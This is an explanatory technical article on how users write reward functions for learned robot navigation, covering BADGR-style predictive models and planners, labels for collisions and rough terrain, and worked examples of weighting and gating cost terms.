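# User-specified reward functions for learned robot navigation: trading goal-reaching against collisions and rough terrain

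## What the user specifies and how the robot uses it

In robot navigation, a user-specified reward function is a rule a person writes to score the consequences of driving as one number, which the robot tries to maximize. For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross a campus to a point given by its GPS coordinates. The direct route crosses bumpy grass, the paved paths are longer, and there are hedges, walls and parked bicycles on the way. The coordinates don't determine whether the robot should shake its cargo on the grass to save a minute, or how close to a hedge it may pass. In one family of learning robots, the user specifies these preferences in a formula after the robot has finished learning.

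Most earlier mobile robots navigated by geometry, detecting obstacles and planning a way around them. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) pointed out in *BADGR* that this can go wrong on a lawn, because a laser scanner registers tall grass as an obstacle even though the robot could drive through it, and the shape of a surface is a poor guide to how much it will shake the robot. BADGR (the Berkeley Autonomous Driving Ground Robot) instead learned from its own driving what it could drive through and how bumpy the ride would be. It took its division of labour from CAPs, the system Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2018) built in *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors*, in which the robot learns to predict what will happen and the user states how much each outcome matters.

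Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from a numerical signal, the reward. Each moment of driving has its own reward, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually discounted so that later ones count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps with a reward of −1 each give a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A policy is the rule a robot uses to pick an action from what it observes. The standard aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted return, as *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) states for robot control.

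BADGR and CAPs add up the rewards, undiscounted, over only a short planning horizon, which is the number of future steps the robot considers when it chooses an action. In CAPs the horizon was 12 to 16 steps of a quarter of a second each, or three to four seconds. In one of its experiments, a model car moving at half a metre per second planned only a metre and a half ahead. That is far too short to predict whether the path around the library leads to the goal, so the goal term of the reward has to stand in for everything beyond the horizon.

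### The predictive model

BADGR used a Clearpath Jackal, a 17-kilogram robot with cameras, a motion sensor, GPS, a compass and a laser scanner. The robot collected its own training data by driving under a random controller for 34 hours in an urban area and 8 hours off-road. Independent random commands would mostly have averaged out to driving straight, so the controller made each command depend on the previous one. This produced curved paths more like those the robot would drive on a real task. After a collision, the robot backed up, turned and continued. Occasionally it flipped over and a person had to set it upright.

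BADGR can learn from all of these 42 hours of driving, even though none of it was aimed at reaching a goal. Its method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from driving by any policy. Some other learning methods can use only data from the policy they are currently training and have to discard it after each update. The dataset contained 720,000 datapoints, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning often uses.

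Software then labeled the recordings with events, which are measurable things that happen to the robot while it drives. The labels recorded whether the robot had collided, whether the ground was bumpy, and where the robot was. A person writes a short piece of code for each event, and Kahn (2020) explained in *BADGR*, a blog post with the same name as the paper, that this code also labels all later drives. The robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and that its sensors can measure, so the method assumes that the sensors can detect the relevant events and that experiencing them, including crashes, is acceptable. The second assumption is reasonable for a small robot on a test site, but much less so for a heavy or expensive one.

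The predictive model is a neural network that takes the current camera image and a sequence of H future actions, each consisting of a forward speed and a turning speed. Image-processing layers compress the image into a list of numbers, which becomes the starting memory of a recurrent network. The recurrent network processes the actions in order and updates its memory after each one. At each step, further layers use the updated memory to predict the probability of a collision, the probability of bumpy ground, and the robot's position. The output is a table of H steps by K events for one image and one plan. Another plan from the same spot produces another table.

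The model needs the whole series of actions as input, not just the next one. Where the robot will be in three seconds depends on what it does in the meantime, so a prediction from the next action alone implicitly depends on the policy that was driving when the data was collected. Kahn and colleagues made this argument for CAPs. Given the full series, the model can learn from random driving to predict the results of deliberate driving.

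Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the recorded events. The loss is summed over all datapoints and over the K events in each one. Continuous events such as position contribute their squared error, so a coordinate that is half a metre off adds 0.25. Yes-or-no events contribute their cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the robot hit the hedge and the network had given that a probability of 0.8, the loss for that event is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the network had given it a probability of 0.1, the loss would be 2.30.

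That sum doesn't include the user's preferences. The network is trained only to predict whether the lawn is bumpy, so the same trained model works for a user whose robot is carrying a tray of glasses and for one who wants to test a new suspension.

### From predictions to a steering command

The user specifies the reward function when sending the robot off. A simplified version for the campus could be metres of progress towards the goal, minus 0.5 for every bumpy step, minus 100 times the probability of a collision. BADGR's formula combines the same quantities differently. Suppose the planner is comparing three plans, and the model has returned the predictions below. Turning speeds are in radians per second, with left as positive.

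| Plan | First turning speed | Progress (m) | Bumpy steps | Collision probability | Score at 0.5 per bump | Score at 0.1 per bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, onto the path | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight, over the lawn | 0 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Right, close to the hedge | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.03 | −2 | −1.6 |

At 0.5 per bump the path wins, and at 0.1 the lawn does. The predictions are identical in both cases.

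BADGR does not just pick the winner, though. Its planner keeps a running best guess, the series of H actions left over from the last time it ran. It shifts that series forward by one step and adds random noise to make N variants. It also blends each action with the one before it, so that the candidates come out as smooth curves. The model predicts the events for every variant and the reward function scores them. The new best guess is a weighted average of all the variants, in which a variant with score R gets the weight

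exp(γR) / (sum of exp(γR) over all variants).

The robot executes the first action of this average, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this routine *model predictive control*. *WestWorld* (2026), which tests a learned model on legged robots, still describes nearly the same loop, under the name model predictive path integral control.

The parameter γ (not the discount factor, which textbooks write with the same letter) sets how strongly the weighting favours the best plans. With γ = 1 and scores of 0, −1 and −2, the three plans get 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the weight, and the turning command is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0 − 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.29, a gentle left turn. With γ = 5, nearly all the weight goes to the plan that takes the path, and the command is 0.50.

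With such a planner, multiplying every term of the reward by five leaves the trade-offs unchanged but makes the robot steer differently, because it has the same effect as raising γ from 1 to 5. CAPs used another optimiser, the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, keeps the best few, samples again around those and repeats. This method uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by five changes nothing. A reward function copied from one robot to another can therefore produce different behaviour even when both have the same model and the same weights.

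Averaging can fail when one good plan passes a tree on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, because their average leads into the tree. Sampling around the previous plan should make this rarer, since the earlier choice of side carries over. Still, Kahn and colleagues found that BADGR needed the averaging planner to plan well. They attributed the planner's advantage over the cross-entropy method to starting from the previous plan, using every sample instead of only the best ones, and linking successive actions.

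### Three places where a reward can enter

BADGR uses the reward only when the robot is planning. A reward can also be used earlier, during training, but changing it afterwards then takes more work.

When the reward is applied at planning time, changing it only requires editing the formula. Kahn and colleagues spent two hours tuning the CAPs reward for a simulated city drive and tried dozens of versions, though they note that even this was not trivial. They compared CAPs with a form of Q-learning that builds the reward into what the network learns. One training run of that method took 12 hours, so two dozen versions would have taken 12 days.

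The user can change the reward without retraining the model only if the new reward depends on events the model already predicts. BADGR predicts collisions, bumps and positions, so a user who wants the robot to avoid puddles cannot write a formula over those three that identifies water. Someone would have to write a labeling rule for puddles, apply it to the stored drives and retrain the model. This can work only if the robot encountered puddles during those drives and its sensors can distinguish them from dry ground.

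Offline reinforcement learning applies the user's reward to stored data. ReViND, the system in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation* (2022), samples moments from old drives, picks a goal for each from the same drive, and computes the reward the robot would have earned had it been heading there. A drive that wandered across a lawn to a lamp post becomes an example of reaching the lamp post, with the user's penalty for bumps subtracted from the reward. Training on these relabelled samples produces a policy and estimates of value, the return to expect from a given situation onwards. These estimates can look well beyond three or four seconds ahead, which is an advantage over BADGR when the good path starts with a detour. But the bump penalty is built into the trained networks, so changing it from 0.5 to 0.1 means recomputing the rewards and retraining, though it requires no new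 driving.

Trial-and-error training in a simulator requires the user to specify the most. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, first trained a navigation model to imitate 100 hours of recorded robot driving, then trained it further in simulation. The reward had terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, following rules such as keeping to the middle of the sidewalk, and moving smoothly, as people do. In real-world tests of 25 scenarios, each repeated five times, the simulation training raised the success rate from 32 to 51 per cent on a wheeled robot and from 34 to 55 per cent on a four-legged one.

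That robot no longer uses the reward function when it drives. A user who would accept the robot staying less centred on the sidewalk in exchange for fewer collisions has to change the formula and repeat the training. He and colleagues train only a small added module at this stage, so retraining takes less computation, but it still requires new simulated driving. An inspector can read a planning-time reward formula and test it on made-up predictions, but has to judge a trained policy by how it drives.

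### Planning with learned models since BADGR

*Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the closest descendant of BADGR, a planner for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Its model uses a height scan of the surrounding ground and the robot's recent motion to predict the robot's position and risk of failure over the next five seconds. The planner evaluates 2,048 candidate plans seven times a second on the robot's onboard computer. The reward has two terms, distance to the goal and failure risk, and the user can change the weight of either without retraining the model.

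The biggest change is that the robot fell and collided in simulation, so real crashes no longer have to be acceptable, as they did for BADGR. Thousands of simulated copies ran at once, and training took about eight hours on a single graphics card. Data from careful real drives through snow and forest and on pavement were then used to correct the model, which cut its position error by roughly a third. The drawback, Roth and colleagues concede, is that simulated failures do not match real ones perfectly, and the real data contain no collisions to check them against.

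Removing the risk term from the planner lowered success surprisingly little, from 88.3 to 85.9 per cent among walls and pillars and from 73.8 to 69.2 per cent on courses with stairs and ramps. Travel times also fell, from 9.2 to 7.7 seconds and from 8.7 to 5.7 seconds respectively. The loss in success was probably small because a robot that fails in the training data stays put from then on. The model therefore predicts no further progress for a plan that runs into a wall, and the plan scores badly on distance even without the risk term. Since much of the penalty for collisions comes from the goal term, a user who reads the formula without knowing what the model predicts would misjudge the effect of the risk weight.

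Other groups have changed what the model predicts. BADGR's network predicts a few numbers per step, while a *world model*, as the term is now used, predicts the robot's next observation, either as an image or as a compressed version of one. *Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains a billion-parameter network on first-person video from robots and people. The network generates the frames the robot would see along a candidate route, and the planner scores the route by how closely the last frame resembles a picture of the destination, so nobody has to label events. The scoring formula also allows large penalties for forbidden actions and unsafe states, such as being at the edge of a cliff, but the reported constraint experiments restrict only actions, for example by requiring the robot to drive forward before turning. To apply the cliff penalty, a user would still need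 a way to recognise a cliff edge in a generated image.

Such models were also slow. *One-Step World Models for Multi-Modal Goal Navigation* (Shen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured more than 155 seconds per plan for the model of Bar and colleagues, which rules out replanning on a moving robot. The paper's own model generates all future frames in one pass and needs 0.8 to 1.3 seconds. The user chooses the objective at test time, which can be matching a picture, matching a phrase, or reaching a coordinate.

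The coordinate objective resembles BADGR's. It is the distance from the end of the plan to the goal, minus a weight times the average depth in the middle of the last predicted image, where depth stands for free space ahead. The distance is measured from the plan's intended endpoint even if a wall blocks the way there, so a plan through the wall still gets full credit for progress. Only the depth term makes the robot cautious, and its weight probably matters more here than the risk weight does on ANYmal.

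In simulation, Shen and colleagues' new model reached 72.7 per cent of picture goals, against 46.7 for the slow model, but about the same share of coordinate goals (50.0 against 50.7). The slow model's images are much more realistic by FID, a common measure for generated images, so realism does not explain the new model's gain on picture goals. The new model's frames are, however, closer to what the robot would actually have seen. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that realism matters less for navigation than whether a prediction helps to rank routes.

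A planner can rank plans poorly even when its predictions are decent. Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, plan with compressed image features and define cost as the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal picture. With an earlier model of this kind, good and bad plans scored about the same, and the planner drifted. They added a short training phase that makes plans score worse the farther they stray from the correct route, and the average heading error fell from 9.1 to 7.6 degrees. The ranking comes from learned features, whereas in BADGR a person wrote it and could read it. The cost has no collision term, and on the real robot a conventional navigation package handles obstacles separately.

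As *SkipWorld* (2026) notes, searching through candidate plans still takes a lot of computation because it runs the world model repeatedly, often redundantly. *NavWAM* (2026) avoids the search by training a network to predict future views, progress towards the goal and the action itself, then using that action directly. The system has driven a real robot in 24 indoor episodes. But without the search, there is no step at which a user's formula could weigh the lawn against the path. Bar and colleagues tried a compromise in which an existing policy proposes 16 or 32 routes and the world model only scores them. With 32 proposals, the trajectory error fell from 1.93 to 1.78, compared with 1.13 when the planner did its own search. A user's reward could also do the scoring in such a scheme, but even a heavy penalty on bumps could not make the robot take the paved path if none of the proposed routes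 did.

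## Choosing the events and deciding how to measure them

Before writing any formula, the user needs to list the events and decide how to measure each one, because the robot learns only about events that it has experienced and that its sensors can measure.

Recordings can lack an important event. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) simulated 2,000 drives to train a failure predictor, and none contained a collision. Ferzana had to add 600 more, 108 of which ended in contact.

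The same event can look different in a new place. When Kahn and colleagues used a BADGR model trained in one area to drive a robot in another, the robot collided in every trial. After three more hours of driving and automatic labeling in the new area, a model trained on both sets of data reached the goal every time, while one trained on only the new data mostly failed. The collision rule still worked in the new area, but the original model hadn't learned what the obstacles there looked like.

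### BADGR's three labels

Software computes BADGR's position, bumpiness and collision labels for four moments in every second of recording.

The robot estimates its position from wheel rotation and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. Such estimates drift, especially when wheels slip. The drift probably matters little over a few seconds, but it matters a good deal for systems that attach labels to places on a map. Jia, Li and How (2025), in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, found that their small robot's position estimate drifted too far to give reliable labels, since a jolt could be assigned to the wrong patch of ground. They trained on data from a steadier robot instead.

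BADGR marks a step as bumpy when the IMU measures an angular velocity above a threshold. This is a reasonable measure because uneven ground rocks the robot's body, but turning also rotates it. If the measurement includes turning, the threshold has to be higher than the robot's turning speeds, or every sharp turn will count as rough ground.

Collisions needed different rules in town and off-road. In town, a step counts as a collision when the LIDAR, the laser scanner, measures an obstacle close by. Kahn and colleagues chose this rule to avoid damaging property, but it means that a "collision" in town can be a near miss. A user who raises the collision weight there is asking for more distance from walls. Off-road, a step counts as a collision when the acceleration and rotation measured by the IMU drop suddenly, because a robot jammed against a log stops moving. This rule requires an actual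 impact or jam. The drop has to be large and abrupt, because the rule could otherwise misfire when a robot rolls off gravel onto asphalt and stops shaking.

Kahn and colleagues dropped the LIDAR rule off-road because it counted grass as an obstacle. The model would have learned to predict a collision whenever the robot drove into a meadow. The user could then get the robot across the meadow only by lowering the collision weight, which would also make it less careful around trees. When surrounded by tall grass, a comparison policy that steered by LIDAR sometimes turned a full circle on the spot, found no free direction and stayed put. BADGR almost always reached the goal and was 1.2 times faster on average.

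Kahn and colleagues note that tall grass has a more uneven surface than gravel but gives a smoother ride. BADGR's roughness label comes from an IMU, so it measures the ride rather than the surface. In the urban tests, BADGR was not told about paved paths. Its average bumpiness was 8.7 with the bumpiness term in its reward and 15.0 without it, compared with 13.3 for the LIDAR policy. All three reached the goal in 25 out of 25 runs.

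Treating an obstacle as passable is more dangerous than avoiding ground the robot could cross. In a simulated grassland, Jia and colleagues hid a rock in tall grass. A planner that used only the shape of the terrain rated the rock and grass about the same, drove straight over the rock and recorded a peak vertical acceleration of 75.8 m/s². Their system, which had also learned from ride measurements, went around the rock and recorded a peak of 4.4 m/s².

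A cheaper approach is to keep the geometric estimate and correct it as the robot drives. Garcia, Aravecchia and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *RoughSense*, fit a flat plane to each patch of a rover's laser scan and take the scatter of the points around it as the predicted vibration. When the rover reaches a patch, its IMU measures the actual vibration, and a simple regression updates two numbers, α and β, so that

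corrected vibration = α × geometric estimate + β.

This correction cut the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.091 to 0.049 in an indoor copy of a lunar landscape, from 0.169 to 0.045 on a rocky lake shore, and from 0.109 to 0.082 in a mine. But because the same α and β apply to the whole map, the correction only adjusts the scale to the rover and cannot separate two surfaces that have the same scatter. For example, if tall grass and a heap of stones both have a geometric estimate of 0.8, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 both become 0.5.

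### How to measure rough ground

BADGR's bumpiness label is yes or no, but many newer systems use a graded one. Jia and colleagues divide the root mean square of the vertical acceleration over a tenth of a second by the robot's speed, then map the result to between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The root mean square is a kind of average that gives large jolts extra weight. The table applies their formula to invented measurements and compares it with a threshold of 2 m/s².

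| Stretch | Vertical acceleration (m/s²) | Speed (m/s) | Above threshold? | Acceleration ÷ speed | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Lawn, driven slowly | 1.5 | 1 | No | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Lawn, driven fast | 3.0 | 2 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Tree roots | 6.0 | 2 | Yes | 3.0 | 0.95 |

With the threshold, driving slowly over the lawn counts the same as driving on the path, and driving fast over it counts the same as driving over the roots. This may be what the user wants if shaking has no effect below a certain level, for example if a load falls over only when the jolt is strong enough. A graded label seems better for suspension wear or passenger comfort.

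The scale of a graded label affects how strongly it separates rough ground from smooth. Acceleration divided by speed is never negative, so the sigmoid's lowest label is 0.5, for perfectly smooth ground. In the table, the label for roots is only about one and a half times the label for the path. Jia and colleagues can raise the label to a power when the planner chooses its speed, and they report that a power of 3 gives a stronger contrast between slow and fast stretches. Cubing the labels in the table raises the ratio of roots to path to about three and a half. A user who sets a weight on "bumpiness" should know whether it multiplies the label or its cube.

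Dividing by speed makes the label depend on the ground rather than on how fast the robot drove. Both lawn rows get the same value, although the fast drive shook the robot twice as much. The planner of Jia and colleagues then multiplies the label by the planned speed, so slowing down reduces the cost. BADGR can skip the division because its model takes the planned speed as an input. The model can learn that driving fast over the lawn is bumpier, provided the training drives covered both speeds.

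The division assumes that shaking grows in proportion to speed. That is roughly right for small bumps and wrong for a ditch, where a car may get stuck at moderate speed and clear the gap at high speed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, give each patch of ground a cost curve over speed:

cost at speed v = A × exp(−(v − μ)² / 2σ²).

A is the highest cost, μ is the speed at which it occurs, and σ sets how quickly the cost falls at other speeds. For a ditch with A = 0.8, μ = 3 m/s and σ = 1 m/s, the cost is 0.8 at 3 m/s but only 0.11 at 1 or 5 m/s. To make the labels, Zhao and colleagues drove over the same terrain several times at different speeds and fitted the curve to the results. They then trained a network to predict A, μ and σ from a height map.

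In simulation, Zhao and colleagues' car drove across a long ditch at low speed, went around it at medium speed and jumped it at high speed. Averaged over ditches and bumps, its detours were 75 per cent shorter than those of the same system with one fixed cost per place. At a real snow-filled ditch, the car crossed in 2.0 seconds, while the fixed-cost version took 5.0 seconds to go around. They acknowledge that giving the curve only one peak is a simplification.

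The user has to decide what is bad about rough ground before choosing between a threshold, a grade and a curve. Shaking is the natural measure for a robot with a fragile load. The label should then exclude shaking that the ground didn't cause. Garcia and colleagues put their rover on foam, let its wheels spin in the air, and found that it vibrated by itself at about 27.5 cycles per second. They filtered out that frequency before computing any labels.

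If the worry is getting stuck, a better measure is how far the robot falls short of its commanded movement. Singh, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *DGT-Map*, use the cost

1 − exp(−4.5 × s²),

where s is the missing fraction of the distance. A simulated vehicle told to cover 5 metres that covers 4 has s = 0.2 and a cost of 0.16. If it covers 2.5 metres, the cost is 0.68, and if it doesn't move at all, 0.99. A vehicle that keeps its speed on a violently bumpy track has a cost of zero, so this label is useless for protecting a tray of glasses.

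Whether a vehicle gets stuck also depends on its type and direction of travel. A van may be able to drive down a slope but not up it, and a long van can ground on a ridge that a jeep drives over. Singh and colleagues therefore learn a separate cost map for each vehicle and for each of eight headings. They also keep a yes-or-no layer for ground that is impassable from every direction, since a graded cost alone does not distinguish a cliff from a passable shortcut with a high cost.

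A third possible concern is the battery. Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, learned a score for this from the IMU, the motors, the estimated movement and the speed commands together, rather than choosing a single sensor. A network compresses a short window of these readings into 16 numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to moments close together in time. A person then picks five minutes of driving on smooth ground, in this case asphalt. The score of any later moment is how closely its 16 numbers match the average for the asphalt. A second network learns to predict the score of the ground ahead from camera images.

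Hindel and colleagues tested the method on 11 kinds of terrain with a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Husky. At one site they trained Spot's camera network on different labels and compared the effort of the resulting routes. They calculated effort from the typical motor current on each terrain and the distance travelled. Routes based on the learned score had an effort of 3.28, compared with 6.18 for a traction label, 6.53 for vibration and 7.98 for motor torque. The torque result is surprising because torque is the label closest to energy use, but Hindel and colleagues say it is too noisy over short intervals to train on.

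The measure of success was energy, so the result doesn't show that vibration is a bad label for someone who wants a smooth ride. The learned score is also harder to weight than acceleration because it has no unit. Sand that bogs the robot down and cobbles that rattle it could both score 0.7, and a user who minds only the rattling couldn't use the score to tell them apart.

The score adapts to the robot. In a forest, the Husky rolled over low branches with little effort while Spot's legs got caught, so the forest got a medium score for the Husky and a low one for Spot. The Husky then took a shortcut through the trees, while Spot went around on gravel. A roughness weight copied from one robot to the other would therefore multiply a different quantity.

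### Labels from a camera

Doors, puddles and lane markings don't shake a robot, so CAPs used image-recognition networks to label them. For an indoor test that imitated parcel delivery, Kahn and colleagues marked the doors by hand in 345 camera images, about 0.2 per cent of those the robot had collected. They trained a detector on these images and used it to label the rest. The event was the fraction of the image that a door takes up. Doors filled an average of 8.1 per cent of the robot's view when the reward included this event, compared with 6.9 per cent when it didn't.

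Labelling a few hundred images takes little effort, and the same method would work for the puddles that BADGR cannot predict. However, CAPs treats the detector's output as the truth, which Kahn and colleagues call a weakness because learned detectors make mistakes. The harm these mistakes do depends on whether they are random.

Suppose a puddle detector misses 20 per cent of puddles and reports one on 5 per cent of dry ground, both at random. A well-trained model will then predict a puddle with probability 0.80 where there is one and 0.05 where there isn't. Driving through a puddle raises the prediction by 0.75 instead of 1, so a penalty of 10 works like a penalty of 7.5. The user can correct for this by raising the weight to 13.3. In general, the effective weight is the written weight times (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

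Changing the weight on an event can't correct systematic errors in detecting it. If the detector mistakes dark, wet-looking asphalt for water, the model learns to predict puddles on every newly surfaced road, and a higher penalty makes the robot avoid good roads even more. If the detector misses puddles in the shade, the robot will treat shaded water as dry ground. The model's test error won't reveal either mistake when the test labels come from the same detector. Someone has to check the labels by eye against a sample of images, preferably one that covers different light, weather and surfaces.

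### Checking the list for gaps and overlaps

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, two of which apply to the list of events before it has weights. The paper treats failing either one as a warning that calls for a closer look.

The first check is for outcomes missing from the reward function, because an outcome it doesn't measure can't affect the score. Under the simplified campus reward from earlier, the paved path scored 0 with 1 metre of progress. A flower bed with soft, level soil could allow 1.5 metres of progress with no bumps and the same collision probability as on the path. It would score 0.5, so the robot would drive over the flowers even if all three predictions were accurate. Changing the weights is a poor remedy, because neither the bumpiness nor the collision term distinguishes the bed from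 the path. The user has to add a flower-bed event, most likely with a camera detector.

One way to find such gaps is to start from a list of what could matter to anyone affected. For cars, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the vehicle. Of these, BADGR's events cover progress, collisions and, roughly, wear. Field tests can also reveal gaps, but not the effect of terrain that the designer never tried. On a 370-metre outdoor run, Jia and colleagues' robot needed human help eight times, five of them because it lost traction on wet ground. They blame the tyres, but their system also had no label for slipping, and a system that measures height and bumpiness rates smooth wet ground as excellent.

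Knox and colleagues also discuss a general penalty for changing the environment, which others have proposed for cases where nobody can list every event to penalise. They warn that it shares some of the risks of shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for behaviour the designer thinks will help. The robot would also need a sensor that detects the change. BADGR's IMU, for example, does not detect crushed tulips.

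The second check is whether two events measure the same outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of penalizing a car for both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair costs already include it.

On a small robot, the overlap often comes from the sensors. Suppose any hard jolt can trigger the collision label, and the robot rolls down a kerb. The kerb is one bumpy step, which should carry a penalty of 0.5. But if one in five kerbs in the training data also triggered the collision label, the model predicts a collision probability of 0.2 at the next kerb. With the campus reward's collision weight of 100, that adds a penalty of 20, so the robot treats the kerb like 41 bumpy steps. A user who sees the robot avoiding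 kerbs may lower the collision weight, which will also make it drive closer to walls.

Counting how often both labels occur at the same moment, and looking at the images from those moments, should reveal this kind of error. Some overlap is legitimate, since a real crash also shakes the robot. Where the overlap is an error, a better collision rule might also require the robot to lose forward speed. The location of the contact is another clue. *Contact Inertial Odometry* (2019) describes a method that estimated this location closely in six frontal collisions with a box 15 centimetres high, and suggests using it to distinguish collisions from rough terrain.

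Double counting can also happen when a label already includes someone's preferences. Zhao and colleagues define terrain cost as 0.8 times rollover risk plus 0.1 times travel time plus 0.1 times energy. A planner that adds its own penalty for slow driving therefore counts time twice. A user who no longer cares about time would have to recompute the labels and retrain the network.

Ferzana built a preference into the predictor itself by penalising missed failures more heavily than false alarms during training. The predictor then caught 97 per cent of collisions, up from 85 per cent, but raised false alarms in 41 per cent of harmless cases. When the extra penalty varied with the situation, it caught 98 per cent of collisions but raised false alarms in 80 per cent of harmless cases. Such a predictor may suit a warning light, but a planner that multiplies its prediction by a large collision weight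 will count the same caution twice, and few plans will still look safe.

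## Writing the goal, collision and roughness terms

Once the events have labels, the user has to combine the predictions into a single score. BADGR's reward is minus the total cost of a plan, and each step of the plan costs

c + aP × [(1 − c) × angle/π + c] + aB × [(1 − c) × b + c].

Here c is the predicted probability of a collision at that step and b is the predicted probability of bumpy ground. The angle is between the direction of the robot's predicted position and the direction of the goal. It is 0 for a plan that heads straight for the goal and π (180 degrees) for one that heads directly away. The user chooses the goal weight aP and the bumpiness weight aB. The collision term has a fixed weight of 1.

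All three terms are costs. Kahn and colleagues call them rewards and put one minus sign in front of the whole sum. The minus sign is easy to misread as applying only to the collision term, an error that would reward the robot for driving over bumpy ground and away from the goal.

The paper doesn't give the values of the two weights. The table uses aP = 1 and aB = 0.5 for four invented steps on the campus.

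| Predicted step | c | angle/π | b | Collision term | Goal term | Bumpiness term | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path, 45° off course | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lawn, straight towards the goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Close to the hedge, 18° off course | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Into the hedge | 1 | any | any | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

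The path is cheapest here. If the user lowered aB to 0.2, the lawn would cost 0.2 and win.

### Putting the terms on one scale

Each of BADGR's terms ranges from 0 to 1 before weighting, which Kahn and colleagues say made the weights easier to set. With aP = 1 and aB = 0.5, the user can easily see that the penalty for a step on ground that is certain to be bumpy is half the penalty for a step directly away from the goal.

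Weights are harder to interpret when the terms have different units. *HALO* (2025), which learns rewards from people's preferences, compares its results with methods that use a hand-written formula, a sum of the distance to the goal in metres weighted by 1/5, the heading error by 1, an obstacle cost by 1/8 and the change in the command by 1. At 50 metres from the goal, the distance part is 10, while the heading part is at most 3.14 if the error is in radians. But a planner only compares plans with each other, so its choice depends on how much each part differs between plans. If the robot can drive 2 metres within the horizon, the best and worst plans differ by 4 metres of remaining distance, which is worth 0.8. Their heading parts can differ by 3.14, so heading has much more influence on the choice.

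Terms between 0 and 1 can mislead in the same way if the candidate plans cover only part of that range. If none of the plans turn back, the angle rarely exceeds 90 degrees, so the goal term usually stays below half its maximum. Before setting weights, the user should run the planner in a few typical places and record how much each term varies between plans.

BADGR's terms are bounded because a probability can't exceed 1 and an angle can't exceed 180 degrees, but distance and vertical acceleration have no fixed maximum. The user can cap each at a chosen maximum and divide by it, but all values above the cap then get the same penalty. For example, with a cap of 5 m/s², jolts of 6 m/s² and 20 m/s² are penalized equally.

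### Making a collision outweigh the other terms

When BADGR's model predicts a certain collision, the formula sets every term to its worst value. Collecting the parts that contain c makes the effect clearer:

cost = (1 − c) × (aP × angle/π + aB × b) + c × (1 + aP + aB).

This is an average over two outcomes. With probability 1 − c the robot avoids a collision, and the cost depends on its direction and how bumpy the ground is. With probability c it crashes, and the cost is 1 + aP + aB however smooth the ground is. A collision therefore switches off the direction and bumpiness terms, which is a form of gating.

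Suppose a user writes the plain sum c + aP × angle/π + aB × b instead, and sets aP to 3 because the robot keeps wandering off course. The penalty for driving straight into a wall is then 1 for that step, while the penalty for turning 90 degrees away from it is 1.5, so the robot chooses the crash. With gating, the penalty for the crash is at least 4. Raising either weight also raises the penalty for a crash, so the user can't accidentally make a crash that is certain to happen score better than a turn.

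Kahn and colleagues write that the collision cost always dominates, but the formula guarantees this only within a single step. In an eight-step plan on smooth ground, with the weights from the table, driving straight ahead and hitting a wall in the last step has a total cost of 2.5. Turning 90 degrees and staying on that course has a cost of 0.5 per step, or 4 in total, so the crash has the lower cost. Whether the robot then hits the wall depends on what the model predicts after an impact. If it predicts a collision in all later steps too, the cost of the crash rises to 5 once the robot is one step closer, and the robot turns away. If it predicts only one step of collision, the cost stays at 2.5 and the robot drives into the wall.

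A rule for the whole plan avoids this. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which trains driving policies on recorded data, scores stretches of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. A stretch gets −5 if the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre at any point, regardless of what else happens in it.

CAPs used a different reward in each of its three tests. Per step, and with the heading error in radians, they were:

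- Simulated forest: 500 × (1 − c) + cos(heading error) − 1
- Simulated city: 50 × (1 − c) − 3 × relative speed error + 5 × lane position − (5/π) × heading error − 0.15 × steering²
- Real corridors: (1 − c) × [1 − (0.1/π) × heading error + 0.05 × door fraction] − 0.01 × steering²

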